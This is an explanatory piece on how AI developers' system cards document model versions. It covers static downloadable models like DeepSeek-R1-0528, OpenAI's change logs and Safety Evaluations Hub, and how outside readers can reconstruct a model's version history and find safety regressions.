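System cards are easier to keep current for models that people can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Meta called Llama 4 a static model in its 2025 card and planned to release any improved versions separately. The Chinese developer DeepSeek puts dates in its model names. Its card for DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on May 28, 2025, compares the model with the original R1 from that January. Accuracy on a mathematics competition, for example, rose from 70% to 87.5%. But the card has no safety results, so users have to find any safety regressions themselves.

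Anyone who suspects that DeepSeek's R1-0528 refuses fewer harmful requests than R1 can download both and run the same test on each, even years later. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in its API in January 2027, outside researchers will no longer be able to test it there and will have to rely on old results. Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its models, normally keeps earlier revisions of each card, so a reader can see what a developer changed even if the developer kept no log.

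### Reconstructing a version's history

Someone investigating an old incident, or choosing whether to upgrade, needs more than the latest card. No developer discussed here provides everything, but most of the pieces exist somewhere:

| What the reader needs | Clearest example | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version, with dates | OpenAI's August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 | The version of the older model in a comparison |
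| Old and new versions on one test | OpenAI's columns for GPT-5.5 Instant | The number of test items |
| A list of tests rerun and results reused | Google's May 2025 card | The same information in OpenAI's tables |
| The settings behind each score | Anthropic's results with and without the claude.ai system prompt | The amount of reasoning |
| Dated edits with old and new values | OpenAI's Astra log, for the dates | The old values |
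| The model itself | Meta and DeepSeek | Access to retired versions of closed models |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reported that OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub to share results on an ongoing basis, because system cards described safety only when a model launched. OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically" but gave no schedule. A page like that could solve much of the problem if it had one row for each model version and test, and kept the old rows when OpenAI changed a test.

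For now, outside readers do much of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the November card four days after it appeared, concentrating on what was new and trying to skip what looked as expected. Even finding the matching passages takes some effort, because OpenAI moved its assessment of catastrophic risks from the tenth section of the Astra card to the second. For later comparisons, it helps to save the PDF on the day of release and again after each entry in the change log.
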